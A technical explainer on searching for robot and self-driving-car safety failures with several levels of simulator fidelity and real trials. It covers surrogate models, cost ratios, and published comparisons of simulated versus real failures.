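# Searching for robot failures with cheap simulators, high-fidelity physics and a few real trials

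## How a failure search uses several levels of realism

Failure search, which control engineers call falsification, tests a robot by looking for conditions under which it breaks a safety requirement. The tester picks a scenario, which is a list of numbers that sets the test conditions, such as speeds, positions, friction and lighting. The robot runs through the scenario, and the tester uses the recording to compute the safety margin, a number that measures how far the run stayed from breaking the requirement. A margin below zero is a failure. The tester uses the results so far to pick the next scenario, and repeats this until a failure turns up or the budget runs out. A run can take place in a crude, fast simulator, in a detailed, slow one, or on the robot itself. Each of these options is called a level, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the real system. High-fidelity runs take more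 time or money, but low-fidelity results are less reliable, so multi-fidelity methods use several levels together.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define the task as finding a disturbance x such that the trajectory f(x) violates the specification. They treat the system as a black box, which the tester can run without understanding how it works. One failing scenario is enough to show that the robot can break the requirement. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the robot always meets it, though each further run adds some confidence. Picking scenarios at random works badly when failures are rare. If one scenario in a thousand fails, 50 random runs have about a 5 per cent chance of finding a failure. The margin helps because it shrinks as a run gets closer to failure, so it can guide the search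 even when every run so far has passed, which a bare pass or fail result can't do.

### Turning a requirement into one number

Take a mobile robot that detects a person 1.5 m ahead while driving at speed v, somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5 m/s. It needs 0.3 s to react, during which it rolls on for 0.3v metres, and then it brakes at 2 m/s², which takes another v²/4 metres. The safety margin is whatever is left of the 1.5 m:

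H(v) = 1.5 − 0.3v − v²/4

At 1 m/s the robot stops 0.95 m short of the person. At 2 m/s the margin is −0.1 m, so the robot hits the person. The margin reaches zero at about 1.92 m/s.

The numbers in the braking example are invented, but the form of the calculation is standard. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) sizes the protective field around an industrial robot by the distance the robot and operator cover during the reaction time and the braking that follows, and the result is also quadratic in speed. In that paper, the operator walks at 1.6 m/s, which the safety standard ISO 13855 sets as the worst case. If the person in the braking example walked toward the robot at that speed, they would cover 1.28 m in the 0.8 s the robot takes to stop from 1 m/s, and the margin would drop from 0.95 m to −0.33 m. The example keeps the person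 still so that a single number, v, describes each scenario.

Most requirements have several conditions. The usual way to get one number out of them is to compute a margin for each condition and keep the smallest. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, tested a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart's position x had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, its momentum p below 1 in absolute value, and the pole's angle θ under 9 degrees from vertical. At any moment, then, the margin is

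min(1 − |x|, 1 − |p|, 9 − |θ|)

and the margin of the whole run is the lowest value this reaches. One broken condition pulls it below zero, however comfortable the others are. Where either of two conditions is enough, the larger value counts instead. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, give the case of a quadcopter that must stay under 3 m when its battery is below 30 per cent. A charged battery b or a low altitude h will do, so the margin is max(b − 0.3, 3 − h).

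Taking the minimum causes two problems. The first is that the margins have different units, so which one is smallest can depend on the units chosen. A run with the cart 0.8 from the centre and the pole leaning 8.5 degrees has raw margins of 0.2 and 0.5, so position looks like the tighter condition. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.2 and 0.06, which makes the pole's angle the tighter one. Rescaling never turns a pass into a failure, but it changes which near misses the search pursues. Corso and colleagues mention rescaling as a remedy when one variable dominates the others, provided the tester knows the range of each. The second problem is that the minimum has kinks where the tightest condition changes, while the statistical models that guide these searches usually assume a smooth function. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by fitting a separate model to each condition and then combining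 the predictions.

### Predicting the runs nobody has made

After a handful of runs the tester knows the margin at a handful of scenarios and has to guess it everywhere else. A surrogate is a statistical model that supplies the guess, and the standard choice is a Gaussian process. Its central assumption is that similar scenarios have similar margins. A function k(x, x′), the kernel, expresses how similar: it is large for scenarios close together and falls towards zero as they move apart. Given the margins y from the runs so far, the Gaussian process assigns to any untried scenario x a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

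m(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

K is the table of kernel values between the scenarios already run, kₓ the list of kernel values between x and each of them, σ² the variance of the noise in a run, and I the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the margins seen so far. The variance starts at k(x, x), its value before any run, and falls by the amount the existing runs reduce the uncertainty at x. For a fixed kernel, a surprising result does not widen the error bars, because the second formula depends on where the runs were but does not include their margins y.

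Suppose the braking robot has made one run, at 2.0 m/s, with a margin of −0.1 m and negligible noise. Before the run, the model has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m at every speed, and its kernel is exp(−(v − v′)²/0.5). At 2.1 m/s the kernel value is 0.98, which gives a predicted margin of −0.098 m with a standard deviation of 0.20 m. At 1.0 m/s the kernel value is only 0.14, so the run barely changes the prediction, which is −0.01 m with a standard deviation of 0.99 m.

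Bayesian optimization uses such predictions to search for failures. It fits the surrogate, picks the next scenario with a formula called the acquisition rule, runs that scenario, adds the result to the data, and repeats. A simple rule, which Ghosh and colleagues build on, picks the scenario with the lowest value of m(x) − √β·s(x), where β sets how much uncertainty counts. A scenario can score low because its predicted margin is bad or because no similar scenario has been run. With √β = 2, the score is −0.49 at 2.1 m/s and −2.0 at 1.0 m/s, so between these two the search tries the unexplored 1.0 m/s first. That run gives a comfortable margin of 0.95 m, which sharply reduces the uncertainty around that speed, so the search next picks a scenario away from it.

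The method suits searches limited to tens of runs because each run informs every later choice. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, says it usually works for continuous functions with no more than about 20 inputs and up to a few hundred evaluations. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies that used it on hardware. They write that "only tens of experiments may suffice" where deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needs millions. They advise starting with a few more runs than there are inputs, for instance four more. That makes five for the braking robot, and eleven for the cart and pole, which has seven uncertain quantities. The computation needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of runs, so the method is worth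 using only where a run takes more resources than the calculation that chooses it.

The estimate of tens of runs comes from controller tuning, where one good setting is enough. A safety tester usually wants to find every region in which the robot fails, but a rule that seeks the lowest margin can use all its runs in one of them. Failure search may therefore need more runs, at least when there are many inputs.

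### The usual ladder of levels

Even a few dozen runs on a physical robot are a burden, because somebody has to set up, charge and reset the robot each time. So testers do most of the work at levels that take less effort, which usually form a ladder of four rungs.

The lowest level of realism is a kinematic simulator, which moves the robot as commanded and ignores forces, so it leaves out any trouble the robot has in following its commands. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) describes one that "teleports" a legged robot once per simulated second to wherever its commanded velocity would take it. The next level is rigid-body physics, with joint torques and contact forces, which the same researchers computed in steps of 1/240 of a second. Their kinematic simulator supplied 10 times as much training experience in 2.3 times less wall-clock time, or about 23 times as much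 per hour.

Photorealistic rendering, the third rung, matters for robots that steer by camera. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists MuJoCo as a widely used engine for contact physics, and Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab among the simulators that emphasize realistic images and sensor models. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares three levels of rendering: a plain renderer, a ray tracer with 4 samples per pixel, and a ray tracer with 32 samples and a denoiser. The physical robot is the top rung. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, rates real-world testing highest for realism but describes it as costly, slow and less reproducible.

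The target level is the most trusted level in a study, and only failures at that level count. It can be a simulator rather than a robot, as with the cart and pole, where it was the more trusted of two simulators.

Ranking simulators on a single scale of realism is also a simplification, because a simulator can model some things well and others poorly. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) distinguishes the fidelity of the equations of motion from that of the sensors and of the surroundings. Extra detail also does not always bring a simulator closer to the robot. Truong and colleagues trained navigation software for Spot, a four-legged robot, in a kinematic simulator and in one with full physics, then tested both versions on five routes through an office lobby, in simulation and in reality. The kinematically trained version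 succeeded every time, while the version trained with full physics succeeded in 20 to 60 per cent of cases. They attributed the difference partly to the slower simulator supplying less experience, and partly to the software adapting to errors in the simulated physics. Although this result concerns training rather than testing, it is a reason to check which simulator is closer to the robot instead of assuming that the more detailed one is.

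### When the cheap level and the robot disagree

Now give the braking robot a kinematic simulator, with no reaction delay and brakes that always manage 3 m/s². Its margin is

L(v) = 1.5 − v²/6

| Speed v (m/s) | L, kinematic simulator (m) | H, real robot (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.29 |
| 1.0 | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | 0.83 | −0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.46 | −0.81 |

L is never negative, so even a million simulated runs would produce no failure, and a tester who tried only simulated failures on the robot would have nothing to test. But the robot hits the person at every speed above 1.92 m/s, and those speeds make up more than a quarter of the range.

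The simulator is still useful here because it ranks the speeds correctly. Both margins fall as the speed rises, and the worst speed in simulation is also the worst in reality. A tester who ran the robot at that speed, whether or not the simulator counted it as a failure, would see the collision on the first trial. The simulator's error is that it misplaces the zero line between passing and failing. A joint statistical model can correct this sort of error by learning the link between L and H from a few runs at both levels, provided that a link learned on a dry floor still holds on a wet one.

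Testers compare two levels with paired runs, which execute the same scenario at both. A scenario that fails at the less realistic level but passes at the target level is a false alarm. One that passes at the less realistic level but fails at the target level is a missed failure, as happens at every speed above 1.92 m/s. The workshop report *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024) attributes both, at least in part, to the gap between simulation and reality. Missed failures are worse. A false alarm uses up a trial on the robot, but that trial exposes the mistake. A missed failure may go unnoticed until it causes an accident, because nobody has a reason to rerun a scenario that passed.

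Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, counted both kinds of error on a small rover that steers by camera. They disturbed patches of the camera image, tried each disturbance twice in the simulator Gazebo, and repeated 60 of them on the physical rover. Of the 120 resulting comparisons, 58 failed in both places, 31 passed in both, 3 failed only in Gazebo (false alarms) and 28 failed only in reality (missed failures). A failure in Gazebo was therefore almost always real, but the physical rover went off the track in 28 of the 59 cases that passed in Gazebo. Sohail and colleagues call missed failures the most critical type of error. Their real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, so some of the 28 may reflect a harder course rather than a poor simulator. They also picked the 60 disturbances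 by stratified sampling, so the proportions may not hold for disturbances in general.

Mismatches like the late reaction and weak brakes in the example also occur with real robots. In *EIDA*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in a light simulator with a simple predefined motion model. On the real robot, at speeds up to 1 m/s, the policy reached the goal without a collision in 4 of 20 trials. A second policy did so in all 20. It was trained on a motion model fitted to recordings of the real robot and had a short history of the robot's velocity as an extra input. Qian and colleagues list actuator response and control latency among the causes of the mismatch, and add that small errors matter more at higher speed because there is less time to correct them. In the braking example, the error also grows with speed, so it is largest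 when the robot has the smallest margin. The simulator overstates the margin by 0.3v + v²/12, which is 0.17 m at 0.5 m/s and 1.27 m at 2.5 m/s.

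## Choosing the levels, matching the scenarios and pricing the runs

The kinematic simulator in the braking example leaves out the reaction delay and the weak brakes, which cause the collision. When a tester removes a detail to save computation, the simulator can no longer reproduce the failures that depend on it. To choose a simpler level, the tester therefore has to guess which details the robot's failures don't depend on.

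### What to leave out

A kinematic simulator doesn't show skidding, overshot turns or late braking. Without contact forces, a simulated robot can't slip, tip over or drop an object, so the simulator is little use for testing a gripper. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) simplifies both motion and sensing for a self-driving car. Its simpler simulator moves the car by a kinematic formula and gives the car's software the true positions of obstacles, while the target simulator has rigid-body physics and a simulated lidar, or laser scanner. The simpler version can't show a crash in which the lidar stops detecting a pedestrian. Crude sensing can also cause false alarms. If the tester adds noise to the measurements, the controller may fail at a task it would manage with the real sensors.

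Turning off shadows hides failures in which a camera-guided robot mistakes a shadow for an obstacle or misses a person standing in one. In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) let an algorithm choose the settings of a driving simulator. The low-fidelity level it chose had no shadows and updated the world twice per simulated second, compared with ten times at the target level. A half-second time step can hide any event shorter than that. In the braking example, a robot moving at 2.5 m/s would cover 1.25 m of its 1.5 m between two updates, and the 0.3 s reaction delay would fit inside one step.

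The time step often makes little difference to the result. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues ran 1,000 random driving scenarios at 10, 20, 30 and 60 updates per simulated second. In 92.5 per cent of them, moving from one rate to the next changed the driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.05. They looked for features that distinguished the other scenarios, such as the shape of the road, and found none. A tester therefore has no obvious way to pick out in advance the scenarios that need the short time step.

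Simplifying the other road users can also save computation. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024), by Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo, mentions traffic that doesn't react to the tested car. Such traffic can't produce a crash in which two drivers each misjudge the other's reaction, and it may produce crashes that a real driver would brake to avoid. The paper also mentions replacing the car's planning software with a smaller imitation, which is riskier because the imitation may not make the same mistakes as the original.

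Their own experiment instead saved computation by using fewer repeated runs. At the full level, each scenario had 32 rollouts, or simulated runs from the same start, and they recorded how close each came to a collision, measured in seconds. The scenario counted as a failure if the 25th percentile of the 32 values fell below a threshold. The reduced level applied the same test to five rollouts picked at random. Suppose 10 of the 32 values fall below the threshold, so the scenario is a failure. With five values, the usual formula for the 25th percentile gives the second smallest, so the reduced level reports a failure only if its five rollouts include at least two of those ten. It misses the failure about half the time.

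Published studies have called very different things low fidelity:

| Study and system | How the cheap level differs from the target | Price of a target run, in cheap runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shahrooei and colleagues, 2022: cart and pole, mountain car, lunar lander | Noise added to the state, or the state rounded to two decimals | 5 (assumed) |
| Shahrooei and colleagues, 2024: cart and pole | Half the force on the cart, simpler integration, noisy and rounded sensors, runs a third as long | 20.8 |
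| Same study: lunar lander | No wind or turbulence, rounded sensors, runs a quarter as long | 4.5 |
| Same study: highway | 23 cars instead of 25, lower update rate, noisy sensors | 14.5 |
| Same study: merging | Gentler traffic, noisy sensors | 2.6 |
| Same study: roundabout | Politer drivers who change lanes more slowly | 27.2 |
| Sinha and colleagues: self-driving car | 5 rollouts instead of 32 | 6.4 |
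| Osikowicz and colleagues: self-driving car | 10 updates per second instead of 60 | 6 |
| Schlichting and colleagues: self-driving car | 2 updates per second instead of 10, no shadows, other camera and lidar savings | about 4 |
| Sorokin and colleagues: two self-driving systems | Kinematic motion and true obstacle positions, or a light 2D simulator | 1.8 to 4 |

Some of these levels are faster only by assumption. Adding noise to the target simulator's state doesn't make it run faster, and the 2022 study assumed its 5-to-1 ratio of computing effort. Others change the test rather than its realism. Politer drivers at a roundabout make an easier scenario, and in the 2024 study Shahrooei and colleagues doubled the force on the cart specifically to make the high-fidelity version harder to balance. Cutting a run to a third of its length misses every failure that develops later. Such pairs can show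 that a search algorithm copes with differences between levels, but they are weaker evidence that it would cope with the differences between a real simulator and a real robot, which nobody designed.

### Learned video as a cheap level

A newer option is a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The robot's control software, or policy, acts on the predicted images, and the network then predicts the next ones. The tester needs a starting picture but no 3D models of the objects in it. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tests eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in generated video and in reality. The video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. Jeon and Ye (2026), in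 *RoboWorld*, report a correlation of 0.989 between their world model's evaluations and real ones.

Those figures compare success rates over many trials. A failure search needs the world model to show the policy failing in the right scenarios, and the evidence on that is much worse. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) picked 60 pairs of neighbouring scenarios in which a small change in an object's position, angle or size cut a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points in a conventional simulator. They ran each pair in seven world models, and in 400 of the 420 comparisons the world model showed a smaller change than the simulator. In one pair, rotating a bottle by 20 degrees took the policy from 100 per cent success to zero in the simulator. Four world models showed an improvement, one showed no change, and two showed a drop of just 20 points. Chance doesn't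 explain these differences, because rerunning the simulator reproduced its original changes to within 2 points on average.

World models can also be wrong about which step of a task fails. In a block-sorting task, 66 per cent of the simulator's runs failed at grasping the small block and 16 per cent at placing a block. In one world model, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent, which would lead an engineer to work on placing instead of grasping.

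A simulator that agrees well with real trials on one set of policies may not do so on the next. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the video. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, describes generated runs that miss failures and so make a policy look better than it is. For now, world models look more useful for suggesting scenes to try on the robot than for ruling scenes out. For example, the DeepMind team edited hazards into pictures, looked for unsafe behaviour in the video their world model generated, and reproduced examples on the real robot.

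### Making a scenario mean the same thing at both levels

Paired runs need a scenario that both levels can run, which is difficult when a parameter exists at only one of them. Suppose the braking robot's scenarios include a wet floor, on which it brakes at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². When the robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s, the wet floor reduces its margin from 0.49 m to −0.08 m, so it hits the person. The kinematic simulator doesn't model friction, so it gives a margin of 1.13 m in both cases.

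The tester can keep friction in the list of numbers even if the simulator doesn't use it. The whole effect of friction then falls in the discrepancy, the part of the target's margin that can't be predicted from the simulator, and only target runs can reveal it. Fixing the floor as dry would bring the levels' results closer together, but the search would then never find the wet-floor collision. Where the simulator allows it, a better option is to translate the parameter, for instance by weakening the simulated brakes when the floor is wet. Shahrooei and colleagues leave the general problem of inputs that differ between levels to future work. Where a scenario can't run at some level, Sinha and colleagues restrict the search to the combinations of scenario and level that exist.

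The same parameter can have different effects at different levels. In one scenario run by Sorokin and colleagues, a pedestrian starts to cross when the car comes within a set distance. If the simulated car accelerates faster at one level, the pedestrian starts earlier there. They therefore ran a pilot study that compared recordings from the two levels using three measures. Euclidean distance compares positions at the same instants. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses time to find the best match, so it tolerates a delay. Hausdorff distance is the farthest that any point on either path lies from the other path, and it ignores timing. Two cars that follow the same line at different speeds have a Hausdorff distance of zero, even if only one of them meets the pedestrian.

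It makes sense to check that the recordings match in the parts the scenario fixes, such as the starting positions and the movements of other agents before the robot has influenced them. The tester shouldn't require the recordings to match completely, since a difference in how the robot moves may be what the higher-fidelity level is meant to show.

Some disagreement between fidelity levels is also due to randomness. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 9,729 scenarios twice at their highest level, with fixed random seeds and a restart after each run, and 1.52 per cent still gave a different result. Repeating some runs at the same level shows how much disagreement to expect from randomness alone.

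In a nested design, every initial scenario that runs at the target level also runs at the lower-fidelity levels, so the results are easy to compare. For the braking robot, a tester might simulate all five speeds in the earlier table and try the real robot at 1 and 2 m/s. The real margin is 0.38 m below the simulated one at 1 m/s and 0.93 m below it at 2 m/s, which suggests that the simulator's error grows with speed. Without nesting, the tester would have to estimate the simulated margin at those speeds before calculating the difference. Shahrooei and colleagues nest only the initial runs, mainly to simplify the computation, and then let the search choose freely. Their 2022 paper reverses the rule, making the lower-fidelity runs a subset of the higher-fidelity ones, which would require at least as many higher-fidelity runs as lower-fidelity ones.

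Osikowicz and colleagues use the opposite of a nested design. Their search removes each scenario from the list after one run at any level, so it never runs the same scenario at two levels. This avoids repetition, but the surrogate has to estimate the difference between levels from scenarios that are similar, not identical.

### What a run costs

Many acquisition rules divide the expected benefit of a run by its price. At a target-to-cheap price ratio of 1.8, the smallest in Sorokin and colleagues' study, a cheap run needs more than 56 per cent of the target run's expected benefit to score higher. At a ratio of 27.2, the threshold falls below 4 per cent. Hossen, Javidian and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Causal Priors* that a search using only the target can do better on the same budget when the cheap levels approximate the target poorly.

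A tester can compare runs on two simulators in seconds or money, as long as they count everything. Osikowicz and colleagues found that computation rises in proportion to the update rate, but also that a car stuck in traffic lengthens a run and that restarting the simulator takes time. If a run takes 60 seconds at the target level and 10 at the cheap one, the ratio is 6. Adding a 20-second restart to both lowers it to 2.7.

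World models also require a lot of computation up front. Training the benchmark version of the model in *BWM* (2026) took about 929 GPU-hours. Spread over 10,000 runs, that is under 6 minutes per run, but over 100 runs it is more than 9 hours per run, which could easily cost more than a trial on the robot.

On a physical robot, the run itself may be the smallest part of a trial's burden. Hossen and colleagues list evaluation time, safety concerns, hardware wear and operational constraints. If the braking robot drives for 10 seconds and then needs 5 minutes of resetting and charging, a trial takes 310 seconds. The risk of damage also varies by scenario. If a collision means two hours of repairs, a scenario with an even chance of collision adds an hour on average. A selection rule that divides by expected time will then avoid the scenarios most likely to fail. Replacing the person with a foam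 dummy is a better solution than assigning those scenarios a large time penalty. For some tests, no penalty would be sensible. The DeepMind report calls hardware evaluation of safety "often simply infeasible" because the scenes can endanger the robot and people.

Shahrooei and colleagues tried to replace guessed prices with measured ones. Their 2024 ratio between the target level H and the cheap level L is

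λ_H / λ_L = (t_H / t_L) × s, where s = (ξ_H · ξ_L) / (‖ξ_H‖ ‖ξ_L‖)

Here t is the run time, ξ is the trajectory written as one list of numbers, and s is the cosine similarity of the two trajectories, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They averaged the run times over ten experiments and the similarities over ten trajectories.

Measuring the ratio is better than assuming 5 to 1, but the formula combines speed with accuracy. If a simulator is 20 times faster than the target and has a similarity of 0.5, the ratio is 10, so 20 simulator runs count as much as two target runs although they take only as long as one. This discourages the use of an inaccurate simulator, but the surrogate already estimates how well the simulator predicts the target, so the method counts the inaccuracy twice. Savings calculated with this ratio also don't measure hours saved.

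Cosine similarity is a poor measure of accuracy for this purpose because it ignores scale. Suppose the simulated robot has travelled 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 m at three moments and the real one 0.7, 1.26 and 1.68 m. The real robot is always 1.4 times as far along, so the similarity is 1, but with a person 1.5 m ahead, only the simulated robot stops in time. The similarity can also be low when the safety margins are identical. If the cart and pole's pole leans left at one level and right at the other, in exact mirror image, the similarity is −1 and the price comes out negative, but the margins are the same because the requirement limits only the size of each quantity. It seems better to state the price in hours or money and use the surrogate to account for accuracy.

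### Searching over the settings themselves

Simulators often have too many settings to try every combination. The simulator that Schlichting and colleagues used has 16 settings that affect fidelity, and the 13 with discrete values alone allow 128,000 combinations. Their method, SAVME, learns which settings to use while it learns which scenarios fail. In each round it draws a scenario and a set of settings, then runs the scenario once at those settings and once at full fidelity. The settings count as a success if both runs have the same pass-or-fail result and the first takes less than a chosen fraction of the second's run time.

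The method counts successes and losses for each value of each setting, and these counts define a probability distribution over that value's success rate. In the next round, it draws a random number from each distribution and, for each setting, uses the value with the highest draw. It therefore often picks values that have done well, but still sometimes tries values with little data. The method learns each setting separately, which Schlichting and colleagues acknowledge may oversimplify, since the effect of one setting can depend on another.

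After 500 rounds on eight types of driving scenario, with relative run time limited to 0.3, SAVME found failures almost 18 times as fast as random testing at full fidelity. Lower fidelity cut the run time to a quarter. The rest of the gain came from learning where failures occur, which raised the share of runs that exposed a failure from 17 to 74 per cent. The learning phase runs everything twice, but it still found more failures than the random baseline within 50 to 80 minutes. Starting from the learned settings also raised the number of failures found in two new types of scenario by 50 to 100 per cent.

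The agreement measure is weak because a simulator can score well without distinguishing failures from successes. At the baseline failure rate of 17 per cent, a simulator in which nothing failed would agree with the target 83 per cent of the time. Once the method concentrates on dangerous scenarios, a simulator in which everything failed would also score well. A tester who cares more about missed failures than false alarms should weight the two separately.

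Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, propose two nested loops. The inner loop looks for the scenario with the lowest safety margin under the current fidelity settings. The outer loop adjusts those settings to reduce the difference between the low-fidelity and high-fidelity trajectories, measured, for instance, by mean squared error. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments. Its outer objective doesn't include run time, so if the full-fidelity settings are among the options, they give an error of zero and are chosen. The tester therefore has to limit the options to keep the simulator fast.

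The theory also assumes that a small change in the settings causes only a small change in the margin. That is doubtful when a setting is either on or off, or when a slightly coarser image determines whether the robot detects a pedestrian. Mean squared error also averages over the whole run, while the margin depends on the run's worst moment. SAVME's comparison of verdicts avoids this averaging, but it does not account for how close each run came to failing.

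## Whether failures in a cheap simulator recur at higher levels

A cheap simulator can agree with the target level in nearly every scenario and still miss most of its failures, because most scenarios pass at both levels. To see this, a tester has to keep four counts apart. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios at both levels, and 20 fail at each:

| | Fails at the target level | Passes at the target level |
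|---|---|---|
| Fails in the cheap simulator | 5 | 15 (false alarms) |
| Passes in the cheap simulator | 15 (missed failures) | 965 |

The two levels agree on 970 scenarios, or 97 per cent. But only 5 of the 20 simulated failures are real, and the simulator misses 15 of the 20 real ones.

The rows of the table give more useful rates. Of the 20 failures in the cheap simulator, 5 are real, so a rerun on the robot has a 25 per cent chance of confirming a simulated failure. Of the 980 cases that pass in the simulator, 15, or 1.5 per cent, fail at the target level. Because passes are so common, these 15 cases make up three quarters of the real failures.

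A tester who reruns only the simulated failures learns how many recur, but not how many failures the simulator missed. Few studies publish either count. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, surveyed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported how often the car passed or failed, or how often its automation had to disengage. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks of paired runs that publish counts for all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and in reality.

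### Driving on a test track and in miniature

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) reran both simulated failures and simulated passes with a real car. The car ran the open-source driving software Apollo and turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, stopped partway and walked on. The scenarios varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian. In a simulator with a detailed copy of the test site, 2 per cent of 1,294 scenarios broke this requirement. The team then picked seven scenarios and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

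The two scenarios that had failed in simulation failed in 5 of 8 track runs, including one collision. The five that had passed in simulation failed in 1 of 15. Simulation was therefore a good way to find scenarios worth testing on the track, although eight runs of two scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. One of those two scenarios failed in two runs and passed in the other two, once with a margin of 3.69 m. A single clean run on the robot is therefore weak evidence that a simulated failure was a false alarm. If a scenario's true failure rate is 5 in 8, a single run has a 3 in 8 chance of passing, and three runs in a row have about a 1 in 19 chance of all passing.

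The missed failure is more worrying. The scenario passed in simulation with a margin of 3.35 m, the second largest of the seven, but on the track the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy in one of three runs, a margin of −0.56 m. The team had classed the scenario as marginal because it was close to scenarios that failed. If they had chosen real trials by simulated margin alone, they would have ranked it near the bottom.

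Ten of the 15 runs used marginal scenarios, where failures are presumably more common, so the 1-in-15 rate shouldn't be applied to all the simulated passes. Doing so would give about 85 real failures among them, against about 16 among the simulated failures. The other five runs used scenarios far from any simulated failure, and all passed. But even if 45 per cent of such runs failed, five in a row would still pass about one time in 20. The study therefore can't show whether most real failures lie among the simulated failures or among the far more numerous passes.

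Some of the disagreement came from the track equipment. Staff started the pedestrian dummy by hand at the end of a countdown, so its timing differed from the plan. Fremont and colleagues corrected for this by taking the actual timing from four track runs and simulating each run five more times. They compared the recordings using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or time. The simulated and real runs still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while repeats of the same simulation differed by 1 to 4. The dummy's inaccurate timing therefore doesn't explain the whole gap.

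Small vehicles make it practical to collect hundreds of pairs of simulated and real runs. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used three neural networks to steer a 1:16 scale car around an 11 m track and a simulated car around a copy of it. They tested each network with camera images corrupted in 19 ways, such as blur, fog or added noise, at five strengths each, which gave 285 pairs of one-lap runs. A run failed if the car left the track, even briefly.

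Of 86 runs that passed in simulation, 25 (29 per cent) failed on the physical car. Subtracting from the published totals gives about 181 runs that failed in both places and about 18 that failed only in simulation. These counts are approximate because the totals differ slightly between two of the paper's analyses. Overall, the simulated and physical results still matched in about 85 per cent of runs.

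Results in simulation and on the physical car differed most with altered brightness, contrast or saturation, where 18 of 45 runs passed in simulation but only 7 on the car. With blur, 21 of 75 runs passed in simulation and 13 on the car. With added noise, the results were nearly the same, with 15 of 60 runs passing in simulation and 17 on the car.

The researchers also tried adversarial patterns, which they computed from each network's training images to make it steer the wrong way. The simulator overstated their effect. Of 36 runs, 32 failed in simulation and 22 on the physical car, and none had a worse outcome on the physical car, so the simulator produced ten false alarms and missed no failures. They suggest that the noise in real images disrupts the patterns. The simulator errs in opposite directions for different disturbances, which a single agreement figure would not show.

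The comparison has a serious weakness because Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulated and the physical car, each on images from its own track. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between the two networks, whereas a failure search would normally run the same software at both levels.

They also looked for a way to tell which simulated passes would fail on the physical car. The best signal was the network's uncertainty, which they measured by processing each image several times with random parts of the network switched off and seeing how much the steering varied. Rerunning only the passes with above-median uncertainty would take 42 trials instead of 86 and find 21 of the 25 missed failures. A random choice of 42 would find about 12. The simulated car's distance from the centre of the lane, which is the closest thing here to a safety margin,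 didn't help. This result and the missed failure on the test track suggest that a search could miss real failures if it relies on the simulated margin to decide which passes need a real trial.

### Drones

Drone testers have reason to expect better agreement, because a simulator can run nearly the same flight software as the aircraft. *Avis* (2021), a tool that simulates sensor faults, is based on this argument. Its simulated software is identical to a real drone's except for the hardware drivers, so a bug in the shared code should appear in both.

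*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested a similar expectation by searching in simulation for faults in how a drone switches between flight modes, then trying six of them in field flights. Four recurred. The two that didn't recur involved the geofence, a virtual boundary the drone must not cross, and the failsafe, which takes over when something goes wrong. Both are largely software functions, so running the same code in simulation and on the drone doesn't seem to be enough to reproduce a fault when the signals that trigger the code differ. The reported validation covers only faults already seen in simulation, so it doesn't estimate how many the simulator missed.

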